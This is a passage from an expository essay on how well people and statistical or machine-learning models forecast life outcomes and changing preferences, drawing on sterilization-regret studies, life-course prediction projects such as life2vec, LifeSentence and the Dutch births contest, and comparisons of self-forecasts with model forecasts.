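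But relatives may repeat the patient's own forecasting errors. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* describes how families of unconscious patients draw on the patient's past remarks, life history and personality before the illness. Some families conclude that the patient could not have coped with disability. She might have said the same while healthy, but the dialysis study suggests that healthy people can be badly wrong about how they would feel if they were ill.

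## Regret after irreversible choices made young

Sterilization is harder to reverse than a written refusal of a ventilator, which a patient can withdraw later. People who choose sterilization in their twenties have decades to find out whether they still want no more children. Most of the research covers women who had a tubal sterilization, in which a surgeon closes, cuts or removes the fallopian tubes.

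### Regret by age at the operation

The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST) followed 11,232 women who were sterilized between 1978 and 1987, at ages 18 to 44. Interviewers asked each woman whether she still thought sterilization had been a good choice for her, and counted "no" as regret, according to Contraceptive Technology Update's *Young age a factor in sterilization regret* (1999). Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues (1999), in *Poststerilization regret*, put the probability of expressing regret within 14 years at 20.3 per cent for women sterilized at 30 or younger and 5.9 per cent for those over 30 at the time. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, they found that the younger women were about twice as likely to express regret.

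These figures are cumulative, so they can only rise over time. In an early CREST report, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), only 2.0 per cent of women regretted the operation after one year and 2.7 per cent after two. Surveys done soon after an operation therefore reveal little about long-term regret.

Younger women also have more time to change their minds. Suppose every woman has a 1.5 per cent chance each year of coming to regret her sterilization, for as long as she could otherwise have had children. Over 14 such years, 19 per cent of women would come to regret it, compared with 6 per cent over 4 years. That is close to the gap in CREST, even though the younger women in this example are no more likely to change their minds in any given year.

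In *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, Danvers and Evans (2022) analysed data on 1,549 sterilized women from the nationally representative 2015–2019 US National Survey of Family Growth. They counted a woman as regretting the operation only if she had had it reversed or definitely wanted to. Of the women who had the operation between 21 and 30, 12.6 per cent regretted it, compared with 6.7 per cent of those who were older. After adjustment for other factors, only age at the interview was reliably associated with regret, and older women reported less of it. Regret may fade as women get used to the result or reach an age when they would not have another child anyway. But the survey interviewed each woman only once, so it cannot show whether any individual's regret faded.

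A newer analysis of the same survey produced a conflicting result. In *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026) found that women who had the operation at 30 or younger had about twice the odds of wanting a reversal, even after adjusting for age at the interview. Their sample was larger (3,344 women for this comparison), and they also counted women who "probably" wanted a reversal. But they adjusted for age at the interview only by dividing women into those up to 30 and those over 30, which treats a woman of 32 like a woman of 48. Some of the effect they attribute to having the operation young may therefore come from being young when interviewed.

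### How the measure changes the rate

In *Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization*, Schmidt (2000) counted the women in CREST who asked about reversing the operation and those who had it reversed.

| Measure | Women | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No longer thought it a good choice | CREST, 30 or younger at operation | 20.3% |
| No longer thought it a good choice | CREST, over 30 at operation | 5.9% |
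| Asked for information about reversal | CREST, all ages | 14.3% |
| Asked for information about reversal | CREST, 18 to 24 at operation | 40.4% |
| Had a reversal | CREST, all ages | 1.1% |
| Had a reversal or definitely wanted one | National survey, 2015–2019 | 10.2% |
| Definitely or probably wanted a reversal | National survey, 2022–2023 | 21.3% |

Asking about reversal is no stricter a test of regret than saying that one regrets the operation. Allen, an editor who reviewed sterilization research for clinicians, puts regret in CREST at 13 per cent across all ages, slightly less than the share who asked about reversal. According to Contraceptive Technology Update, almost half of the young women who expressed regret had also asked about reversal. If the same was true of older women, more than half of those who asked had never told an interviewer that sterilization was the wrong choice.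 Some may have been curious about their options, and others may have had doubts that passed before the next interview.

Counting reversals, by contrast, understates regret. Chiang and colleagues found that only 0.6 per cent of women who wanted a reversal had had one. A reversal also doesn't prove regret. One man in a French study of vasectomy had his reversed because he wanted another child, but he planned to have a second vasectomy afterwards and said he did not regret the first.

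How much age seems to matter also depends on how regret is measured. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 studies, found that women sterilized at 30 or younger were about twice as likely as older women to express regret. But they were 3.5 to 18 times as likely to ask about reversal, and about 8 times as likely to have a reversal or be assessed for in vitro fertilization. A woman of 45 who regrets her sterilization has little reason to ask a surgeon about reversing it, so requests and reversals partly reflect how many fertile years a woman has left.

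People can also want another child without wanting their sterilization reversed. GLOWM's *Sterilization*, a chapter in an online medical library, reports that in the 1982 round of the national survey, 26 per cent of sterilized women wanted more children but only 10 per cent wanted a reversal.

The same problems would arise in measuring regret about tattoos. A survey at a laser clinic would find regret in nearly every patient, because people go there to have tattoos removed. A count of removals among everyone with a tattoo would miss people who dislike theirs but can't afford treatment or don't mind enough to get it. To learn whether age matters, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of tattooed people whether they regret each tattoo and how old they were when they got it, and allow for how long they have had it.

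### Vasectomy

Women are about as likely to regret a husband's vasectomy as their own sterilization. *Women's Regret After Sterilization Procedures* (Walling, 2002) summarises a study by Jamieson and colleagues that followed 3,672 women who had a tubal sterilization and 525 whose husbands had a vasectomy. Within five years, 7.0 per cent of the women who had been sterilized and 6.1 per cent of those whose husbands had a vasectomy had expressed regret. Age at the operation predicted regret only among the women who had been sterilized.

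Estimates of how many men regret a vasectomy vary widely. Degraeve, Tosco and colleagues (2025), in *Definition of a European pre-vasectomy scoring system to identify patients at risk*, surveyed 594 Belgian men who had had a vasectomy in the previous 15 years and found that 12.3 per cent had some regret. Men who were under 35 when they had the operation had about three times the odds of regret. Galano, Tillou and colleagues, in *A few minutes of surgery for a lifetime of regret*, interviewed 274 men from one French hospital by telephone. Only 6 of them (2.2 per cent) regretted the vasectomy, and age made no detectable difference.

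The Belgian figure is probably too high for vasectomy patients in general. Degraeve and colleagues deliberately included men who had had a reversal among the 1,200 they contacted, and only half of those contacted took part. The French figure may understate lifelong regret, because the average follow-up was about three and a half years, while the Belgian men who had regrets typically took four years to express them. Galano and colleagues also suggest that the delay French law requires before a vasectomy discourages men who are unsure. Their study provides little evidence about young men, because the median age was 39 and only six men had regrets.

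### People who have no children

Among women in CREST who were sterilized at 30 or younger, regret depended heavily on whether they had children and how old the youngest was.

| Time since birth of youngest child | Regret within 14 years |
|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 22.3% |
| 2–3 years | 16.2% |
| 4–7 years | 11.3% |
| 8 years or more | 8.3% |
| No previous births | 6.3% |

Young women without children regretted sterilization about as rarely as women over 30 did, but they were probably unusually determined. *Sterilization in the childfree population* (Parker, Bryant and Morse, 2023) reports that American obstetricians in the 1970s followed a rule that a woman could be sterilized only if her age multiplied by her number of children was at least 120. A woman of 30 needed four children, and a childless woman could never qualify. Childless women who had the operation a few years later may still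 have had to persuade a reluctant doctor.

Parker and colleagues surveyed 403 American adults who had no biological children and had sought or were seeking sterilization. Of the 149 sterilized participants who answered questions about regret, 98 per cent said they had never regretted it, and none had considered a reversal. According to Healio's *Few adults without biological children regret decision for permanent contraception* (2024), 99 per cent strongly agreed that sterilization had been the right decision.

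These answers come from people who responded to advertisements on Reddit, TikTok and other social media. People who came to regret the operation may have stopped reading the forums where the survey was advertised. Only 5 per cent of all participants were 40 or older and more than half were under 30, so few of those who had been sterilized can have lived with the result for long. In *Regret in the Modern Contraceptive Landscape*, Rodowa, Waddington and Pudwell (2024) also advertised on social media, for any Canadian who had had a tubal sterilization, but found higher regret, at 15.9 per cent of 844 respondents. Most of those respondents were at least 46.

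Chiang and colleagues found the opposite of the CREST pattern, with childless women far more likely than mothers to want a reversal. But under 1 per cent of the sterilized women in their sample, about 30 people, were childless, so the estimate is uncertain. None of the 13 childless men in the French study had regrets, but this is equally weak evidence. Researchers may soon have larger groups to follow. *Vasectomy in the absence of paternity pre- and post-COVID* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the share of childless men in a sample of Canadian vasectomy patients rose from 6 to 16 per cent after the pandemic.

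### What regret shows about the forecast

People may regret sterilization because they mispredicted what they would want, or for other reasons, such as a change of partner. Four of the six French men with regrets had a new partner. Such a man may have correctly predicted that he would never want another child with his wife, and his only mistake may have been to assume that the marriage would last.

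Some of these changes were foreseeable. In Jamieson and colleagues' study, women who reported substantial conflict with their partner before a tubal sterilization were more than five times as likely to request a reversal later as women who did not. Among women whose husbands had a vasectomy instead, those who reported such conflict were more than 25 times as likely to request a reversal. These women knew about the conflict when they decided, and might have predicted their later preferences better by asking what they would want if they separated.

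Other people received poor advice or did not choose freely. Among Rodowa and colleagues' respondents, 9.5 per cent reported some coercion, 4.5 per cent had not known that the procedure was considered permanent, and a third did not recall discussing other methods. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34 per cent of people who had read the US government's consent form still thought the operation was reversible. A woman who believes this may accurately predict that she might want a child one day and still have the operation.

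Changed wishes seem to explain much of the regret among younger women. In CREST, the most common reason they gave was that they now wanted a different number of children. But a new partner can also cause that change, so a woman's stated reason doesn't show whether her values changed or only her circumstances.

Projection bias might explain why regret was so common among women with a baby, who may have decided while they were exhausted. In CREST, regret was lower the older the youngest child was, which fits this explanation. However, a woman whose youngest child is eight has also had longer to decide that her family is complete. Chiang and colleagues found no reliable link between regret and having the operation just after a birth, after adjusting for age and other factors. Sterilization records alone therefore offer little support for projection bias.

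Low regret does not prove that a forecast was right. Research on predicted feelings suggests that people come to terms with what they can't change. A woman who would have loved having a third child may sincerely say at 45 that two were enough.

### Whether people foresee their chance of regret

A woman may choose sterilization knowing that she might regret it. Suppose 100 women each think they have a 10 per cent chance of regret, and each decides that decades without worrying about pregnancy are worth that risk. If 10 later regret the operation, their forecasts were accurate as a group, and none of them necessarily made a bad decision. If 20 regret it, they underestimated the risk as a group. Researchers need to ask for a probability before the operation and then follow the women for many years to distinguish these cases. The regret rates in CREST and the national survey don't show how likely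 the women thought regret was.

People's memories of what they thought when they made a choice are a poor substitute for a record from the time. Nearly all the sterilized participants in Parker and colleagues' study said they had thought the operation was a good choice when they had it. But we can't tell from this how sure they were, and people who are pleased with a decision may remember having fewer doubts than they did.

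People's guesses about how others will feel provide a little more evidence. In *Exploring undergraduates attitudes toward sterilization* (2025), students expected regret to be significantly more common after tubal sterilization than after vasectomy. Jamieson and colleagues found only a small difference. However, they asked women about both operations, and the students may have been thinking of men's feelings about vasectomy.

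People may also misjudge how bad regret would be. Rodowa and colleagues' respondents averaged 19.3 on a regret scale from 0 to 100, so strong regret was uncommon. If people overestimate how much regret would affect their everyday lives, as they do with other bad events, they could fear it too much even while underestimating how likely it is.

Researchers can partly predict who will regret a vasectomy, but with many false alarms. Degraeve and colleagues built a score from a man's age, his impulsiveness and whether he leaves contraception to his partner or to nobody. They report that it identifies 98 per cent of men who have regrets and correctly clears 53 per cent of the others. If 12 men in 100 would regret a vasectomy, the score would flag nearly all 12, along with about 41 who would not. They measured the score's accuracy on the same men whose answers they used to build it, so it would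 probably do worse with new patients.

### The people whom doctors refused

Regret rates cover only people who were sterilized. Others wanted the operation but could not get it, and they may regret that. The philosopher McQueen describes Holly Brockwell, a British woman whose doctors refused to sterilize her at 26 and turned down three more requests over the next three years. In Parker and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of those who answered a question about barriers had been unable to find a willing doctor.

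Doctors often refuse sterilisation requests because they expect regret. Providers interviewed for *Vasectomy provider decision-making balancing autonomy and non-maleficence* were more cautious with young men, though some set the age threshold at 21, others at 27 and others at 30. Hintz and Brown analysed Reddit accounts in *Childfree by choice* and found that doctors who mentioned a patient's age or the risk of regret were less likely to approve the operation.

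Published regret rates are hard to apply to everyone who asks, because they cover only people whose doctors agreed. Granting every request would lead to more regret if doctors are good at recognising people who will change their minds. But if doctors mostly turn away people who are young but certain, the rate might be no higher, and many refusals would not have prevented any regret.

*Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* is a rare follow-up of 45 women who could not have the postpartum sterilization they had requested because of the pandemic, rather than a doctor's doubts about them. Of the 35 women researchers had information on 18 months later, 12 had had the operation, 17 were still waiting and 6 no longer wanted it. Most of these wishes therefore lasted, but the women's median age was 34 and they typically had two children, so the result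 may not apply to childless women of 25. The six who withdrew may have wanted another child or been satisfied with another method of contraception.

*The Right to Informed Choice* asked 360 women who had had a caesarean without being sterilized whether they would have chosen sterilization if a doctor had offered it. A third (119) thought they would have, and 118 of them said they would still be happy with that choice. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a woman who has since come to want another baby is unlikely to say she would have accepted. The question therefore filters out most of the women who would have had regrets.

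A better study would survey everyone who asks for sterilization, including those whom doctors refuse, repeatedly over 15 or 20 years. Even then, the answers would be hard to compare. A woman whose doctor refused her at 26 and who has a child at 33 will probably be glad of the child and may think the doctor was right. If she had been sterilized, she might have been just as glad of her life without children.

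## How well machines predict individual life courses

The score used to identify men likely to regret a vasectomy is based on only three facts about each man. Other researchers have given computers thousands of facts about each person, or years of official records, to find out how predictable individual lives are.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe a contest they held in 2017, before releasing the study's data from age 15. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from data up to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance),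 the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the main carer took part in job training. The teams built their models using the outcomes of half the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

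A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11 per cent smaller than when predicting the average for everyone, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3 per cent smaller. For example, if predicting the average grade for every child typically missed by 0.70 points, the best model would typically miss by 0.63.

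Elaborate methods hardly improved the predictions. Salganik and colleagues also tested a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a closely related one, measured when the child was 9. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They all missed the unusual cases, such as children with very high or low grades and families who were evicted.

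This agreement suggests that the data, rather than the methods, limited the results. But the data had far more variables than families, so a model could easily fit patterns that occurred only by chance. The contest therefore could not show whether records of many more people would have helped.

### How life2vec reads a life as a sequence

Danish registers record the jobs, incomes, home municipalities and hospital diagnoses of the whole population. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) trained life2vec, a transformer, on these records. Transformers, the neural networks best known as the basis of language models, learn from the order of items in a sequence.

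Savcisens and colleagues first translated the records from 2008 to 2015 into an artificial language. They gave a code word, or token, to each of 704 types of diagnosis, 359 types of job, 100 levels of income and so on. Each wage payment became a "sentence" of three to seven tokens, and each hospital visit became a sentence of two or three tokens. They attached the date and the person's age to each event.

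The network represents each token as a list of 280 numbers. In each of its layers, a calculation called attention updates every token's numbers using those of other tokens. It gives each of the others a relevance score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all the tokens

Suppose the network is updating the token for a hospital visit, and the only other tokens are "sick leave", with a score of 2, and the person's municipality, with a score of 0. These scores give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the hospital visit's updated numbers mostly reflect the sick leave. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the scores.

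In the first of two training stages, the researchers selected 30 per cent of the tokens in each life, hid most of them and trained the network to fill the gaps. After each attempt, the computer compared the prediction with the actual token and changed the network slightly to make the right answer more likely. The researchers also shuffled the events in some lives and trained the network to detect the shuffling. By the end, the network had arranged the 100 income levels in the correct order, although their labels did not indicate the order.

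In the second stage, the researchers replaced the gap-filling part of the network with one that scores a person's risk of dying within four years of 1 January 2016. They trained it on people aged 35 to 55 and tested it on other people in that age range. The table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that a method predicts correctly. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

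| Method | Information used | Balanced accuracy | Corrected Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life table | Age and sex | 55.5% | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | Yearly counts of each token | 63.9% | 0.15 |
| Simple neural network | Yearly counts of each token | 76.8% | 0.34 |
| Recurrent neural network | Full sequence | 77.8% | 0.37 |
| life2vec | Full sequence | 78.8% | 0.41 |

Savcisens and colleagues report that life2vec outperformed the other methods by 11 per cent on the measure in the last column, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Its balanced accuracy was one percentage point higher than that of the older recurrent network. The simple neural network used only counts of events and came within two points of life2vec, so most of the improvement over the life table came from detailed records and a flexible method, not from the transformer.

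Savcisens and colleagues present these results as evidence that detailed data make individual lives more predictable than the Fragile Families Challenge suggested. That may be true of early death, which often follows a recorded illness. But even with equally detailed records, researchers might not have been able to predict which families would be evicted.

Researchers also used life2vec to predict how 9,794 people answered four questions about extraversion, such as whether they felt cheerful on most days. It did better than random guessing on all four and clearly better than the recurrent network on two. Records of jobs and hospital visits therefore contain some information about personality.

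### LifeSentence

Few countries have registers as detailed as Denmark's. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to work with data on far fewer people by starting from a language model already trained on ordinary text. They took data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, described each person's life events in words, such as "apprenticeship" or the name of an illness, and trained the model further on these descriptions. They kept a fifth of the 65,606 people in their data for testing.

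The researchers gave the model 18 tasks. In some, it predicted the next event or the rest of a life, and in others it made predictions with part of the history missing. Others tested its general knowledge of life courses, for example by having it put shuffled events in order. The table shows how often several methods correctly predicted the next event.

| Method | Right type of event | Right type and right age |
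|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees combined) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Transformer trained only on the panel | 50.4% | 8.8% |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than XGBoost at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when. Its summary gives a threefold improvement over the best alternatives at predicting both together, but the improvement calculated from these figures is 2.4-fold. The transformer not pretrained on text predicted the type of event less accurately than logistic regression, which suggests that 65,000 lives are too few to train a transformer from scratch.

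The task is easier than it sounds because the models had to predict only which event would come next, not whether anything would happen in a given year. Some events follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. Liu and colleagues also assigned retirement at 67 to everyone without a record of retiring earlier, so a model can predict those retirements by learning the rule, without learning anything about the person.

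Longer forecasts were less exact. When the researchers named a future event and asked when it would happen, LifeSentence was off by 4.2 years on average. When it predicted the rest of a person's recorded life, typically 23 years, the overlap between predicted and actual types of event averaged 0.63. This measure divides the number of types that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. A forecast of marriage, a new job, retirement and divorce would score 0.6 if the first three happened and the person had a child instead of divorcing.

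LifeSentence was very good at some of the general tasks. When the researchers inserted an event at random into the record of someone's life, LifeSentence found it 93.9 per cent of the time. This shows that it had learned what German lives usually look like, but not that it could predict how one life would depart from the pattern.

### Predicting who will have a child

In a 2024 contest described in *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues asked teams to use data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams built elaborate models, while others worked just as hard to perfect simpler ones. In the first part of the contest, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. In the second, 12 teams used registers covering nearly 6 million people, with information on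 their families, homes, jobs, incomes, neighbours and colleagues.

Three measures describe the results. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who had one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Data | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Simple regression on basic facts | 49% | 12% | 0.19 |
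| Registers | Best model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Survey | Simple regression on basic facts | 39% | 18% | 0.25 |
| Survey | Best model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

The basic facts were age, sex, education, partnership status, whether the person had children and the age of the youngest. The best models, both based on decision trees, scored about three times as high as the simple regressions, but this exaggerates their advantage. The regressions predicted a birth only if its probability was above 50 per cent, whereas several teams chose the cut-off that maximised their F1. With a lower cut-off, the regressions would have missed fewer births.

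A transformer trained on sequences of life events and a language model trained on written life histories each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the decision trees. The teams had limited time on the supercomputer, and the language model had only 8 billion parameters to LifeSentence's 24 billion, so a larger one might do better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about LifeSentence's lead over XGBoost, because researchers who compare their own new model with older methods have less incentive to perfect the older ones than rival teams do.

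The survey data produced a higher score partly because 22 per cent of people in them had a child, compared with 15 per cent in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the 0.59 for the registers. Much of the survey's predictive power came from questions about people's plans to have children, which the registers don't record.

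### Why the predictions fall short

One reason is chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated its effect by simulating a population in which everyone with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive every month. Chance determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and a few people who did not want a child had one because contraception failed. The researchers then fitted a model that used age, partnership and wishes, the only other things that mattered in the simulation. It scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey population and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the register population, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception.

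By this estimate, reproductive chance accounts for roughly a quarter to just over half of the gap between the best survey model and a perfect score, and for 10 to 30 per cent of the corresponding gap for the registers. Chance probably plays a larger role than this, because the simulation left out unexpected job losses and break-ups and assumed that for three years nobody changed their mind about having a child. However, some of what it treated as chance, such as differences in fertility between people of the same age, might be predictable from medical or genetic data.

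Missing information also limits the models. The contest's registers contained no medical records, and most survey members had dropped out before researchers could learn whether they had a child. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, partly because the registers had information that the survey lacked. Data on more people would help less, since the register model improved very little when trained on more than about 100,000 people, although almost 4 million were available.

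Measurement error matters more for some outcomes than others. Registers record births almost perfectly, but researchers measure grit with a questionnaire. In one of the student studies described earlier, students' scores on a five-item personality questionnaire had a correlation of about 0.8 with their scores two weeks later. If the grit questionnaire was equally reliable, a model that perfectly predicted each child's true level of grit would have an R² of about 0.8. The best models had an R² of 0.05, so measurement error in the outcome cannot be the main reason they failed.

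Real forecasts are harder than any of these tests because society changes. In all four projects, the models learned from some people and made predictions about others who lived through the same years. The Dutch models, for example, learned from births between 2021 and 2023 and predicted other people's births in the same period, so their training data already included births during the pandemic. A forecast of births between 2027 and 2029 has to rely on patterns from earlier years, which may no longer hold. Savcisens and colleagues likewise warn that life2vec may not work well beyond 2020.

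### Ranking people by risk and predicting one person's future

A model can be good at ranking people and still be poor at predicting what any one of them will do. Given one person who had a child and one who did not, the simple regression on the Dutch registers gave the first a higher probability of having a child 79 per cent of the time. Yet it identified only 12 per cent of the people who had a child. Its predictions were correct for 85 per cent of people overall, but predicting that nobody would have a child would have been correct just as often.

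This happens because a person can be much more likely than others to have a new child and still be more likely not to have one. Suppose 100 women each have a 40 per cent chance of giving birth within three years. A good model will rank them above most of the population and correctly predict about 40 births in total. But because each woman will probably not give birth, the model will predict no birth for each of them and miss every birth that occurs.

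Rare events cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 100 people in middle age will die within four years, and that a model correctly classifies 79 per cent of those who die and 79 per cent of those who survive, about the same as life2vec's balanced accuracy. Among 10,000 people, it will flag 79 who die and 2,079 who survive, so fewer than 4 per cent of the people it flags will die. That is still more than three times the average risk, so the flag could help a health service decide whom to invite for a check-up, but it would not justify telling someone that she is going to die. Savcisens and colleagues state that life2vec is not intended for judging individuals.

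A model that accurately estimated each person's probability of an outcome would be more useful than one that gave only a yes or no. LifeSentence produces a single life story with no reliable indication of how likely it is, and Liu and colleagues say this must change before anyone applies the model to individuals.

### Predicting tastes and values

These projects mostly predicted events, which are poor evidence of what people want. A woman may remain childless because she never wanted children, or because she wanted them and never found a partner. A model could therefore predict correctly whether she has children but not whether she wanted them, or vice versa.

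The few results that go beyond events provide little evidence about how well machines predict changing preferences. Grit, a trait, was among the outcomes that the Fragile Families teams predicted worst. Savcisens and colleagues used life2vec to estimate people's answers to a personality questionnaire, but not how those answers would change. Liu and colleagues used LifeSentence to estimate people's life satisfaction, but they gave it the accompanying life events. It reproduced the average fall in satisfaction after a diagnosis, but that doesn't show that it can forecast how one person will feel before anyone knows that she will become ill.

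Researchers could adapt the Dutch contest to test predictions of values directly, by asking teams to predict each person's later answers to the survey's questions about values. The survey has included questions on personality, values and social attitudes every year or two since about 2008, but the teams used the answers only to predict births. A model's predictions would show that it had learned something about how values change only if they were more accurate than assuming that everyone will answer as they did last time.

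## Whether models can forecast preference change better than the person

A contest to predict Dutch survey members' later values would rank models against each other. To show whether a model predicts a person's values better than she does, the researchers would also need to ask her for a forecast.

### The test

Suppose a woman of thirty rates the importance of success in her life at 70 out of 100 and predicts the rating she will give at forty. A model also predicts her rating at forty, using only records up to the day she answers, and the researchers do not show her its forecast. Ten years later they ask her again and measure how far each forecast was from her answer. If they do this with thousands of people, they can compare the average errors to see whether the model predicts better than the people themselves.

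Researchers should also compare both forecasts with two simple guesses. One is "no change", which here means 70. The other is the average rating at forty among similar women who also answered 70 at thirty. Matching on the first answer is important because some of those who say 70 are feeling unusually ambitious that day, and their later ratings will tend to be lower even if their values stay the same. A model that had learned only this would beat "no change" without predicting any real change.

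Suppose people's forecasts of their own ratings miss by 16 points on average. Predicting no change misses by 15, predicting that each person will change as similar people usually do misses by 13, and the model misses by 12. The model beats the people by 4 points, but 3 of those come from knowing how similar people usually change, which they could have looked up in a table. Random error in the ratings also limits how accurate any forecast can be. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, even a forecast that matched a person's true score exactly would miss their actual answer by about 8 points on average.

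No published study appears to meet all these conditions. The nearest ones each lack something.

| What was predicted | Person's own forecast | Model's forecast | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction nine years later | Yes | No | No model took part |
| Mood a minute to three hours later | Yes | Yes | Moods are not lasting preferences |
| A birth within three years | Stated intention | Yes | A birth is not a preference |
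| Ratings of unfamiliar films | Yes | Yes | Tastes need not have changed |
| Survey answers, by a digital copy | No | Yes | People had little time to change |

In the American panel that Harris and Busseri analysed (first row), people's present satisfaction predicted their later ranking better than their own forecasts did, so on that measure assuming no change was more accurate than asking them. The evidence on life-course models has a gap, since Liu and colleagues, for example, compared LifeSentence with other programs and not with people's expectations of their own lives.

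### Another person's experience

The simplest alternative to a person's own forecast is a report from someone who has already had the experience. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some women saw his profile and photograph. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately, although most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

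A stranger's report describes a real date, so it avoids the mistakes people make when they imagine one. But it can still mislead, because two women may not like the same man. Suppose women's enjoyment of a date with him varies around the average with a standard deviation of 15 points. A prediction based on one other woman's rating will typically be off by about 21 points (15 × √2), while one based on the average of many women's ratings will be off by only 15. A woman whose own guess from his profile would be off by 25 points should prefer even a single report. For something that divides people more, such as free jazz, she may do better to trust her own guess.

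Averaging many such reports gives an informal estimate of how similar people changed. Someone considering a move to the country could ask people who moved there five years ago, although those who hated it may have left. For changes over decades, the people who can report are a generation older, so some of what they say will reflect when they were born.

### Moods, births and films

Takano and Ehring (2024), in *Affective forecasting as an adaptive learning process*, compared people's forecasts of their own moods with those of a Kalman filter, a statistical method that revises its forecast after each new measurement. In its simplest form, the rule is

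new forecast = old forecast + K × (latest rating − old forecast)

where K is a number between 0 and 1. If the old forecast of someone's happiness was 50, she now reports 70, and K is 0.3, the new forecast is 56. A person who projects her present mood onto the future behaves as if K were close to 1, and predicts something near 70.

In two studies, with 62 and 87 participants, people predicted how they would feel one to three hours later. The filter made smaller errors than they did, with effect sizes of 0.42 and 0.30. If the differences follow a bell curve, the filter was more accurate than about 66 per cent of the people in one study and 62 per cent in the other. In a third study, 91 people predicted their mood one minute ahead, and their accuracy did not differ reliably from the filter's. People relied heavily on their present mood in all three studies, which reduces accuracy only a little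 over one minute but more over three hours.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the people. They always rated their present mood just before making a forecast, which probably encouraged them to repeat that rating. Researchers also have to estimate K from each person's ratings, and if they include ratings from late in the study, the filter's earlier forecasts depend on information that nobody had at the time. However, people could take into account their plans for that afternoon, which the filter could not.

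The Dutch birth contest covered years instead of hours. Sivak and colleagues fitted a regression that used only survey members' answers about whether and when they intended to have a child. Its F1 score was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the best model. Only 38 per cent of the submitted models did better than the regression, although the teams had hundreds of variables and a choice of methods.

The best model also used people's stated plans. When Sivak and colleagues retrained it and another leading model without those plans, performance dropped substantially. The contest therefore shows how much a model can add to a person's stated plans, but it gives no example of a model winning without them. Intending to do something also differs from predicting that you will. A woman of 43 may intend to have a child while knowing that she probably won't conceive, and researchers would have to ask her for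 a probability to learn what she expects.

Film ratings are a comparison closer to taste. MovieLens is a non-commercial website where people rate films and receive predictions of how they would rate others. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) showed users only the title and poster of films they had not seen and asked how they expected to rate them. They report that users' expectations were correct on average for the films they went on to watch.

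That finding is weak evidence about relative accuracy. The economists fitted a line through zero to the expected and later ratings, and its slope was 1. But the slope would still be about 0.95 if the expected and later ratings were completely unrelated, both averaged 3.5 stars, and the expected ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8. A more useful finding is that people's errors were larger when they had said they were unsure, so they had some idea of which forecasts to trust.

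The same team later published data that other researchers could use to compare people's forecasts directly with a model's. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) reports that the website asked for users' expectations of films about 3 million times between March 2023 and May 2024, and received 28,457 answers from 3,199 users. The data also include those users' ratings and the recommendations they saw. For each film a user later watched, researchers could check whether the user's own expectation, a model's prediction or other users' average rating was closest to the rating the user gave. Fewer than 1 per cent of the requests got an answer, so the results might apply only to people who enjoy thinking about their taste in films.

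Even this would test only whether people can predict a new experience. To test whether they can predict a change in what they like, researchers would have to ask them how they will rate a favourite film in ten years, and then show it to them again ten years later.

### Digital copies of people

A digital copy, or digital twin, is a language model instructed to answer questions as a particular person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of long interviews and had it answer survey questions as each interviewee. People do not always repeat their answers, so the researchers questioned the interviewees again a short time later and divided each copy's accuracy by the person's consistency. For example, if a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers and her copy matches 60 per cent, the copy scores 0.75. On the survey questions,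 the copies' accuracy came fairly close to the people's consistency.

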